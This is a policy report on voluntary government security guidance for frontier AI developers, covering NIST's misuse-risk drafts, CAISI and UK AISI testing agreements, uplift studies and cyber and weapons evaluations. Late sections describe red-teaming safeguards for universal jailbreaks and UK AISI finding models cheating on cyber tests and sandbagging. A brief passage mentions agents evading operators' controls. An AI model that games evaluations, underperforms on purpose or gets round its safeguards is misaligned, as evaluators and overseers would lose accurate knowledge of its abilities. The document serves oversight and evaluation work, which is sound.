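# Voluntary government security guidance for frontier AI developers: incentives, uptake and effect on misuse

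## Voluntary guidance, its sources and the threats it addresses

Voluntary guidance in AI security consists of the practices, tests and promises that a government asks of an AI developer without a legal penalty for refusing. Governments direct it mainly at developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known of these developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The guidance deals with misuse, a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm, which is a separate problem from harm that a model causes unprompted. Officials focus most of their testing on computer network exploitation, which means breaking into computer systems to take information or keep access, and on the making of weapons, above all chemical and biological ones.

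### Four ways of asking

The simplest form of voluntary guidance is a set of written practices. The main American example is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST lets companies meet its objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate", and a developer can adopt only some of them, or none, without breaking the law.

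A testing agreement, signed by one developer and one government institute, sets the terms on which government scientists may examine the developer's models. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing center inside NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and renegotiated them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the agreements cover every major American frontier lab, though its count leaves out Meta.

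Early access means that a government gets a model before the public does. It overlaps with testing agreements, since testers usually want to see a model before release. But the CAISI agreements also cover tests after release, and a government can ask for early access without a standing agreement. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, made early access a separate federal programme.

Several companies may also sign public promises to take certain actions at a government's request. The White House collected a set of these promises in 2023 and another in September 2026, when President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will monitor the second set, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

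A binding rule differs from all of these because a legislature or regulator sets the duty and can punish a breach. ABC News drew a comparison with cars, which the US road safety agency crash-tests, publishing the data and setting national standards. CAISI has no such power over AI models, and it sees unreleased ones because the companies provide them. The distinction between voluntary and binding is less clear in practice than in law, because a government that cannot fine a company for refusing a test may still control its exports or its federal contracts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

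### Uplift, safeguards and open weights

NIST defines misuse risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and it asks developers to count only the part that their model adds. This added part is usually called uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what they could do with other available tools. If 5 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory task with a search engine and textbooks, and 20 in 100 can do it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The same model might add nothing for a professional virologist, so an uplift figure is of little use without knowing whose ability was measured and which tools the model was compared with.

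An "uplift study" tests this with people. Participants use the model as an assistant on a task that stands in for the dangerous one, and experts grade their written plans or measure what happens in the laboratory. NIST regards such studies as the only directly meaningful measure where nobody can cleanly divide the work between person and machine. The method is still unsettled. On 24 November 2026 the agency asked for comments on a draft devoted to it, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's new official term for AI.)

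Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse. A developer can build them into the model by removing dangerous material from the training data or by training the model to refuse harmful requests. It can also add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers (smaller programs that screen users' inputs and the model's answers), identity checks on accounts, and staff who review suspicious activity. NIST calls safeguards "often brittle", since a model that refuses a request will often comply once the user rewords it. American guidance therefore addresses what a model could do with its safeguards off. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" to include a model with dangerous capabilities even if the developer sells it with safeguards in place, and NIST adopted this definition.

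Open-weight models are hard to safeguard. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and modify the model, including by training away its refusals. The surrounding safeguards no longer apply because the model runs on the user's own machine, and the developer cannot recall it. Some of these models also come from companies outside the reach of American requests. CAISI has evaluated several from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but it can only examine such models and publish its findings.

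### How a model can help an intruder

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, often following the "kill chain" that engineers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. Versions differ, but roughly, the intruder studies the target, prepares tools, gets in, secures lasting access, spreads to more valuable machines, and then carries out the goal, which may be copying files, encrypting them for ransom or breaking something. NIST suggests that developers identify the bottlenecks in such a chain, meaning the steps that currently hold back a given type of attacker, and ask whether the model makes those steps easier. Attackers already automate a good deal with ordinary software, so the model's effect has to be measured against what that software already lets them do.

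Studying a target is mostly tedious reading of public information, which a language model does quickly. Preparation depends more on scarce skill. The attacker needs a flaw in the target's software, and the most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. NIST takes their high price on the grey market as a sign that many attackers cannot find their own. A model that could find them would let those attackers target better-defended systems. Common website flaws are far easier to find than flaws in operating systems or firewalls, so a government learns very little from a report that a model "can find vulnerabilities" without details of which kind.

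Attackers often rely on an email to break into a system. A message written for one recipient may fool people more often than a mass mailing. It takes time to write, but an AI model cuts most of that time.

Before entering a network, an attacker can run a model hundreds of times against a private copy of a program and needs only one success. After entry, one clumsy attempt may set off an alarm if the network is closely monitored. A model's success rate can therefore be high enough for preparing an attack but too low for carrying it out, which is why NIST wants developers to consider the defences a model would face as well as its score on isolated tasks.

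NIST sorts the possible gains to attackers into automation (more attacks for the same effort), attainment (better odds for each attack) and accessibility (more people able to attack). Automation may matter as much as the more familiar worry that novices will become hackers. Many targets are safe today because attacking them would earn too little to justify an expert's time. If a model acting as an agent, using software tools over many steps with little supervision, can carry out most of an attack cheaply, those targets become worth attacking.

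### Chemical, biological and explosive weapons

A weapons project needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST separates technical barriers, the scientific difficulties of making and delivering an agent, from operational barriers such as facilities, supplies, money, staff and suppliers' checks on their customers. A model can directly help someone overcome technical barriers by explaining literature, combining fields that one person rarely masters, or suggesting why an experiment failed. It cannot supply a laboratory, and can at most help someone work out what they could do without or how to get past a supplier's checks. NIST also includes a motivational barrier, because a project that looks hopeless deters people, and a model's help may make it look manageable.

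Experts dispute whether models can pass on tacit knowledge, the skill that written protocols leave out and that scientists usually learn at the bench from someone who already has it. NIST lists tacit knowledge among the barriers that models may reduce. If a model can teach it through step-by-step troubleshooting, one of the strongest protections against amateur biology weakens; if not, good answers on a written test are weak evidence of real danger. Laboratory uplift studies are the way to find out.

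The balance differs by weapon. A transmissible disease can spread far beyond the place of release, so quantity matters less and biological skill matters more. A chemical agent harms only the people it reaches, so controls on materials matter more. Knowledge is probably the weakest barrier to making conventional explosives, because instructions have circulated in print and online for decades. Governments rely heavily on restricting and monitoring sales of the ingredients. A model is likely to provide less uplift for explosives.

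How much a model adds to the threat also depends on who uses it. State programmes already employ experts, so a model adds little. A lone amateur may learn a great deal but have nowhere to apply it, and NIST notes that overcoming the technical barriers without the operational ones may limit the harm. On that reasoning, the worrying cases are those between these extremes, such as a trained scientist acting alone or a violent group with some money and access to a laboratory. There have been too few attacks to give a reliable baseline for any of these actors.

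### What governments know and what developers know

A company may see a customer ask a string of odd questions about a pathogen and have no idea which ones matter. A government weapons specialist might know at once, but never sees the questions. Much of the case for voluntary guidance rests on this gap between what companies see and what government specialists know.

Governments hold intelligence on which groups are seeking weapons or breaking into networks, and on what stopped earlier attempts. They also employ weapons experts who cannot discuss what they know in public. NIST acknowledges that developers may lack the expertise to assess some risks, and that acting out a realistic attack may be too dangerous or unethical. Developers have the model, records of its training, logs of what people ask it and some knowledge of who those people are. Outsiders can see none of this unless the developer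 shares it.

The testing agreements are an attempt to combine developers' access to their models with the government's expertise. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure the underlying capability, and that the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Specialists from across government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The need for secrecy still limits what can be shared. Developers need a detailed account of how an attack might work in order to test for it, but the same account would be useful to an attacker, so NIST advises care over who receives one.

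### The government bodies

CAISI is the main American body and has had three names. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department announced CAISI as its replacement (ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Space.com, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses "CAISI" for all three periods.

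The center has roles that can conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and helps write voluntary standards. It is also industry's primary contact in the US government and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

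The center is small and unsettled. ABC News reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted four days in April 2026 and the next about three months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in as director. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the center has no permanent legal standing until Congress passes such a bill. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others expect the move to bring it influence and money. ABC News also reported that the center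 has stopped publishing its research, although NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's counterpart. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and has run joint pre-release tests with the American center.

Three older agencies have experience defending networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence for the United States and protects its military and classified systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that the NSA and CISA both worked with NIST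 on voluntary guidance about responding to AI incidents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on security. In November 2023 it published guidelines with CISA on building AI systems securely.

### Dates

The first White House promises date from July 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October and gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developers. NIST released its first draft on misuse in July 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements that year. The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Days later President Trump revoked Biden's order. CAISI replaced the Safety Institute in June 2025, and in July the administration's AI Action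 Plan gave it the lead on national security evaluations. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came in May 2026. Executive Order 14409 and the export restrictions on Anthropic followed in June, and the second White House promises and the "super intelligence" order came in September. At the start of December 2026, NIST was still taking comments on its uplift draft, with a deadline of 22 February 2027.

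## What the written guidance asks developers to do

NIST AI 800-1 is still the most detailed American guidance on how frontier developers should manage misuse risk, although it appears never to have got past its second draft.

The second draft, from January 2025, is much longer than the first and has seven objectives. Under each, NIST suggests practices, gives advice on doing them well, and lists documentation that would show an outsider whether the developer had done them. If a company uses its own methods instead, NIST suggests that it keep equally detailed records and explain why those methods work at least as well. Nobody checks whether companies follow the guidance, so an outsider could check a company's claims only against these records, and only if the company shares them. NIST also acknowledges that developers can't yet fully meet some of the objectives because the science isn't advanced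 enough.

### Before training

For Objective 1 (identify potential misuse risk), NIST recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities before it exists, using "proxy models", which are models already in use that probably resemble it. The developer looks for evidence of how often people have misused those models, how useful they were for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards held. It then writes "threat profiles", each describing a type of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the harm that would follow. The developer then estimates the misuse risk for each profile.

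The records NIST suggests keeping include the proxy models, the list of profiles with reasons for thinking it covers enough, and the risk assessments. NIST also suggests comparing the company's past predictions with what happened after earlier releases. This comparison may be the most useful record, because it would show whether the company's forecasts are reliable.

Under Objective 2, the developer makes a plan. It matches each capability it expects with suitable safeguards, explains what evidence would show that they are adequate, and sets aside the staff and time to build them. It also settles in advance how it will decide on release. The records NIST lists include the concrete steps the company will take if later tests show that the safeguards fall short. It makes sense to write these steps down early, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to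 judge its safeguards adequate.

Objective 3 concerns break-ins and theft. NIST qualifies it with "if necessary" because only some models are dangerous enough to need careful guarding. It asks developers to assess who might try to get at the model, including their own employees, and they may have specialists attempt a break-in. NIST is unusually firm in advising developers to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises. For their records, developers summarize the evidence on theft and the security measures in place.

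### Testing and release

Under Objective 4, NIST recommends that developers test the model during training, after training, and once it is part of a product. It suggests starting with cheap automated tests and running realistic ones only if the cheap ones cannot rule out a danger. Testers should get the best performance possible from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, since attackers will do the same. Developers should record the tasks and results for each threat profile, describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and explain how the tasks relate to real harm.

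A "red team" tests the safeguards by attacking the system as a hostile user would. NIST recommends giving the team a precise goal, at least as much information as an attacker would have, and protection from legal action. Attackers will usually have far more time, so the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier. The developer records who was on the team, how much time and what access they had, and how far they got.

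Appendix C, on measurement, explains how to choose tests. Failing an easy task is good evidence that a model is safe, because a model that cannot spot a security flaw in ten lines of code is very unlikely to find one in a web browser. A model that can spot the flaw may still be unable to find one in a browser, so easy tests stop being informative once models pass them. NIST acknowledges in its biology appendix that this had already happened for many tasks by January 2025, when leading models often matched human experts.

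Objective 5 covers the release decision. It asks the developer to gather evidence that its safeguards work before relying on them, estimate the "residual risk" that remains with the safeguards in place, and consider changing or delaying the release if that risk is too high. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep finding new ways to use the model after release. The main thing the developer records is why it judges the risk to be within its own tolerance. The possible safeguards listed in Appendix B range from filtering the training data to delaying the model's development. They also include measures for the developer's own staff, such as logging their use of the most dangerous models or allowing them to use those models only in pairs.

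### After release

For Objective 6, NIST recommends that developers scan usage for signs of misuse, with automated filters first and human reviewers for what the filters flag. Companies that sell or host the model should do the same and report back to the developer. Developers should also prepare their response to incidents, with drills if the stakes justify them, and reward people who report problems. They should offer outside researchers a "safe harbor", a published promise not to sue them or close their accounts for good-faith testing. NIST suggests paying these researchers bounties for the weaknesses they find. Developers should document how they monitor each distribution channel, how they know the monitoring works, and their policies on disclosure, safe harbor and bounties.

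The central practice under Objective 7, which covers disclosure, is to publish a report and update it with each major version of the model. The report covers test methods and results, safeguards, relevant facts about the training data, and how the company reached its decisions. The developer can leave out details that would help attackers or weaken its defences. NIST also recommends sharing fuller information with other companies in the industry and sending verified reports of misuse to incident databases. The records for this objective are the public report, a list of who receives the fuller information, and a description of how the company reports incidents.

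### The appendix on chemical and biological misuse

Appendix D applies the objectives to chemical and biological weapons. A developer cannot study every attack, so NIST suggests ranking scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much uplift the model would give, and how likely it is to get the attacker past the barriers.

The testing advice starts with question sets, then moves to long practical tasks, expert probing of the model, and finally uplift studies. NIST gives detailed advice on running uplift studies. Participants should have roughly the same skills as the attackers they represent. The groups with and without the model must not share information, and the sample must be large enough to rule out a worrying effect. Laboratory studies should allow time for several attempts, since people typically improve a lot after failing once. NIST also recommends examining the best performers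 closely, because a small average gain can hide large gains by a few people.

Testers can safely check whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus by using a harmless virus that is about as hard to produce. A developer with less money can instead compare its model with another one. If laboratory studies show that model A gives serious help with making a virus, and model B does much worse than A on questions about fixing failed experiments, the developer may conclude that B's risk is manageable. This works only for a model weaker than one already studied, so it is of little use for the most capable model available.

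NIST then sorts capabilities by how much legitimate use they have and suggests matching controls on access.

| Type of capability | Examples | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing literature, planning experiments | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Solving laboratory problems, running automated laboratories, designing or making agents | Proof of affiliation with an institution and closer monitoring as well |
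| Predominantly harmful | Spreading an agent, evading suppliers' checks | Highly restricted access and continuous monitoring |

Developers can also remove dangerous biology from the training data, but NIST doubts that this is enough, because a model may infer the missing information from related biology. Removal also deprives legitimate researchers of a useful tool. NIST also encourages developers to work with companies that make DNA to order, for instance by attaching signed certificates to AI-generated designs so that a supplier can see where a design came from and what it is for.

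### The appendix on cyber misuse

Testing is easier for the hacking risks in Appendix E, because a model can attack real software inside a sealed network without hurting anyone. NIST distinguishes these tests from "capture the flag" contests, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. These contests are smaller than real software and designed to be solvable, so a model's score does not directly measure its ability to hack real systems. They are better for comparing one model with another or with human experts.

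Safeguards are harder to design because a request to find flaws in code reads the same whether it comes from the programmer or an attacker, and an attacker can split a malicious job into innocent-looking pieces. NIST accepts that a developer may be unable to block all such requests without also blocking honest users. It therefore puts more weight on who is asking, through user accounts, monitoring over longer periods, and early access for verified defenders.

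### A worked example

Suppose a developer's current model finds 20 of 100 flaws that testers have planted in open-source programs, and the company expects its next model to find about 50. (All the figures in this example are invented, apart from one share of working time that comes from Appendix E.)

To forecast misuse, the developer looks at what criminals have done with its current model and a competitor's, using both as proxies. It then writes two threat profiles based on the same skill, one of a ransomware gang that wants many cheap break-ins at ordinary companies and one of a state espionage group that wants a few unknown flaws in firewalls.

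NIST offers a simple calculation for the gang. If finding flaws takes 20% of the gang's working time and the new model could do all of it, each attack takes 80% as long, so the gang can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such gangs cause $1 billion of damage a year, the model adds $250 million. NIST warns that the true figure could be lower, because the easiest targets run out, or higher, because cheaper attacks attract new criminals. The developer also has to subtract whatever existing hacking software already automates. For the espionage group, whose attacks are rare and severe, the developer multiplies the damage from one attack by the increase in its likelihood, using experts' estimates of both.

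Before training starts, the company writes a plan for each possible result. If the model improves only at finding common website flaws, the company will rely on account monitoring and refusals. If the model can find flaws in operating systems or firewalls, the company will give defenders access first. The company also has specialists attack its own network, since the espionage group might prefer to steal the model.

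To measure the model's hacking ability, the developer runs capture-the-flag puzzles on early versions during training. The new model beats the old one, so this inexpensive test has not ruled out a danger. The developer then tests the model on real programs with newly planted flaws, whose solutions cannot have been in the training data. It gives the model a debugger and the other tools a human expert would use, and tunes the prompts on a separate set of problems to avoid inflating the final score. It allows many attempts per program, as an attacker with a private copy would have, and records what they cost. It includes several types of flaw because skill with memory errors is weak evidence of skill with badly designed login systems.

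The model finds 55 of the 100 flaws, including 6 of the 20 in operating systems and firewalls, where the old model found none. A red team then poses as programmers checking their own code to try to get the same results from the version with safeguards, and usually succeeds.

The company now has to decide how to release the model. Refusals will clearly not be enough, so it follows its plan and gives the model to verified software maintainers and security firms for three months, then opens it to everyone, with accounts and monitoring. NIST cautions that such a head start helps less than it seems to, because many organisations are slow to install fixes and some old systems can no longer receive them. The company has to estimate the remaining risk, add a margin for better hacking tools that others will build around the model later, and judge whether the total is tolerable.

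The guidance does not help developers judge whether 6 out of 20 is too many. A less cautious company could get the same result, release the model to everyone the same day, and still say that it had followed every practice.

The company publishes a report that gives the test methods, the scores, an outline of the safeguards, and the reasons for the staged release. The report leaves out unfixed flaws and details that would help people evade the monitoring. The company can share its fuller threat profiles with other developers and the government. After release, the company watches accounts, hacker forums and security advisories. A year later, it compares the damage it finds with its forecast and uses the comparison as the starting point for the next model.

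### Why theft of the weights matters

The accounts, the monitoring and the head start for defenders all depend on the model staying on the developer's servers. Anyone who holds a stolen copy can use it like an open-weight model, without those safeguards. They can also train it on any dangerous material that the developer filtered out of the original training data.

NIST separates unauthorised access (breaking in) from unauthorised use, where a customer with a legitimate account tricks the model or breaks the terms of service. It also points out that people who want a model for hacking may be able to hack the company that owns it. How much security a model needs depends on who is likely to target it. For many biological risks, NIST thinks identity checks and access limits will keep out unsophisticated users, and that a developer may not need the strongest protection for its weights unless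 it expects a well-resourced attacker. Its suggestions include blocking very large data transfers out of the network, requiring two people to approve access to the weights, and defending against "extraction attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by asking it many questions.

For everything else, NIST refers developers to existing cybersecurity standards. Two sets of guidance deal specifically with AI. One is *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published in November 2023 with the support of agencies from 18 countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation, and apply to any organisation that provides an AI system, including one that builds on somebody else's model. They ask providers to work out how an attacker might target the system, check their suppliers, and protect the weights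 from direct copying and from reconstruction through repeated queries. They also ask providers to publish cryptographic fingerprints of model files, so that users can detect tampering, and to release a model only after testing its security.

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, also voluntary, followed in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover similar topics and also ask owners to securely delete models and data when a system is retired. This helps prevent misuse because a forgotten copy of a retired model is as useful to a thief as a current one. The code is closer than the American draft to becoming a formal standard, since ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on it in April 2025.

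Both documents are mainly about attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting the training data or hiding malicious instructions in a web page that the model will read. A company could follow them fully and still sell a model that writes effective malware for its customers. They support the misuse guidance by addressing model theft, but do little to replace the rest of it.

### What critics said and how NIST responded

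Trade groups broadly welcomed the 2024 draft. In *Why the NIST AISI Guidance on Managing Misuse Risk Could Benefit From Refinements*, Bethany Abbate and Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called it an important first step. Researchers had more substantial complaints, many of which appear in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (2024) by Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

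In 2024, NIST told developers to set a risk threshold by deciding how much risk they would find unacceptable for each threat profile, and to release a model only if its estimated risk was within that limit. NIST gave no figures, so each company would have set its own. The main objection from Schuett and colleagues was that risk estimates are too unreliable to settle the release decision. They preferred capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do unless adequate safeguards are in place. A company can test directly whether its model finds flaws in firewalls, but estimating the probability that someone will use it to black out a city is close to guesswork.

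The 2025 draft has no thresholds of either type. NIST kept the idea of matching safeguards to capabilities but no longer asks companies to name a limit, only to consider their "organizational risk tolerances". It also softened other passages. The 2024 draft said developers could modify, delay or cancel a release that was too risky, but the 2025 draft omits cancelling. The 2024 draft also advised relying on outside red teams with real independence from the developer, whereas the 2025 draft treats independence as one of several factors in choosing a team.

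Without any limit, an outsider reading a company's report cannot tell whether the company has broken its own rules. A precise limit on a quantity that nobody can measure gives false comfort, which is a reason to leave such a limit out. But capability thresholds would have avoided that problem, and several leading developers already used them.

The next complaint was about weak measurement. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that a model may do well on a test of weapons knowledge because it has memorised the answers, and a model with real knowledge may still be no help to a user who cannot draw it out. They asked NIST to tell developers to check their tests against uplift studies and evidence from actual use. NIST did respond to this complaint, adding an appendix on measurement and two on weapons and hacking. It now also recommends comparing test scores with what happened after similar models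 were released. The advice is better, though the methods it describes are still immature, as NIST says repeatedly.

Schuett and colleagues wanted the guidance to treat open-weight models separately, including more thorough risk assessment before release and a recommendation not to publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. NIST did not go that far, but according to its summary of the changes, it revised the text so that developers of open models could apply it in proportion to their risks. The 2025 draft suggests offering a model through the developer's own servers before publishing the weights, trying training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and working with hosting sites to counter versions modified for misuse. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open models, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The draft still does not indicate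 when a model is too dangerous to publish.

NIST's 2025 draft has much more guidance for the supply chain than the 2024 draft, which named other companies but gave them little to do. The new draft has a section for eight groups, from the cloud companies that store model weights to the users who notice misuse. Hosting sites and app stores, for example, can ban harmful uses in their terms of service and look for violations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the addition in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

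NIST did not act on some requests, and kept the definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's executive order, which depends on vague phrases such as "high levels of performance". Schuett and colleagues counted at least 180 published models large enough that they might meet the definition, and suggested that NIST describe models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations as likely to qualify. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted that the definition leaves out some specialised biological models. NIST acknowledges in the 2025 draft that smaller specialised models can be dangerous, but leaves them out of scope.

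In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, asked AISI to consider systems in which many AI agents interact, because misuse could spread from one agent to another. The 2025 draft of the guidance covers agents in its discussion of hacking tests but not in its advice on monitoring after release. This omission seems more serious now that companies run large groups of agents together.

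The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) were among those who commented in the second round. The Institute drew on its research into open models and past compliance failures. NIST has apparently not published a third draft in response.

### What has happened to the draft since

The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, almost two months after President Trump revoked the order that had called for the guidance. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still listed no further step. No final version or formal withdrawal appears to have followed since.

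NIST has instead published guidance on related subjects, including its Generative AI Profile. The final profile came out in July 2024 alongside the first misuse draft and suggests more than 200 actions for twelve types of risk, according to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024). Weapons information is only one of the twelve, so the profile covers it in much less depth than the misuse draft does.

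In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which is for organisations of all kinds. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes three areas of focus: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. The third area addresses misuse by making targets harder to break into, regardless of what the AI developer has done. A NIST manager expected the next draft in summer 2026, along with more specific security controls that CAISI was helping to write, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

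The guidance remains weak on monitoring after release. CAISI held three workshops on the subject in 2025, and in the resulting report NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as tracking incidents. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. As ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, these concern agents that get around their operators' controls without instruction, a different problem from misuse. The practices include notifying the government, which Schuett and colleagues had wanted NIST to recommend for misuse risks two years earlier. The November 2026 draft on uplift studies comes closest to directly continuing NIST AI 800-1, but it covers only one of that document's testing methods.

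## How government institutes test models before release

A developer that follows the written guidance tests its own model and judges the results. Testing agreements also let government scientists, who have no launch date to meet, test the model. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release, six months before the American center announced its first agreements.

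### What the companies agree to

CAISI's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding, which usually create no legal duties. They gave the center access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST said the center would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and before the end of the year they published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

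The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover the same kind of work. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. One of those priorities is competition with other countries. According to NIST, the agreements should help the government understand where that competition stands and help companies improve their products. Experts from other agencies regularly comment on the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

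The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some covered models that the companies had still not released. But the total also includes tests after release, and NIST's announcement has no breakdown, so an outsider cannot tell how often the center tested a model while the company could still easily change its plans.

UK AISI also relies on developers' consent. AISI wrote in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, AISI and CAISI announced collaborations with Microsoft on the same day.

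### Getting inside the model

For capability tests, companies often supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, without some or all of its training to refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them its safeguard designs, a record of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on prohibited content and live scores from its classifiers.

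OpenAI gave UK AISI about as much access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The company also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that testers could continue after behaviour that would have got a customer banned.

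Real attackers don't get the help that government testers get. OpenAI points out that UK AISI found some failures that a malicious user would have struggled to find. A flaw found with that help may therefore be less of an immediate danger than it seems. But if testers find nothing even with help, the safeguards are probably good, whereas finding nothing from an ordinary account would show very little.

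### Measuring capability

The capability test that needs the fewest resources is a set of several hundred automatically scored questions. For hacking, UK AISI moves on to capture-the-flag puzzles and then to "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack. AISI says that experts build the hosts, services and flaws of a range and usually arrange them in a chain, so that each success makes the next step possible.

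One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps is useful because a pass-or-fail score would have been zero for Opus 4.6, even though it got halfway on average.

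The scores depend heavily on how much computing a tester pays for. UK AISI let several models use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each attempt at The Last Ones. It later found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast AI seems to be improving. A government that tests on a tight budget could easily conclude that a model is safer than it is.

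Models can also cheat on tests, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the test, its score doesn't show how it would perform on real networks, so evaluators have to read through the record of what it did. The institute has built software to help them, since an agent may work for many hours. It has also studied "sandbagging", where a model does worse on a test than it could, and tested ten ways to detect it.

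The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI thinks skill in cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. Every developer wants those improvements, so developers cannot avoid this kind of scrutiny by leaving hacking out of a model's training.

### Testing and repairing the safeguards

A capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a mediocre one with none, so the institutes test safeguards separately from capabilities. They mostly look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests, so that an attacker doesn't need to find a new method for each one.

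The testers and the company go back and forth during these tests. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and for the GPT-5 model. The institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again. The two teams met about once a week until after OpenAI had released both products, in July and August. Anthropic and its government testers communicated daily at critical times. Testers therefore often deliver the "private report" as a stream of messages during the test, and the company may fix some flaws while the testers are still looking for others.

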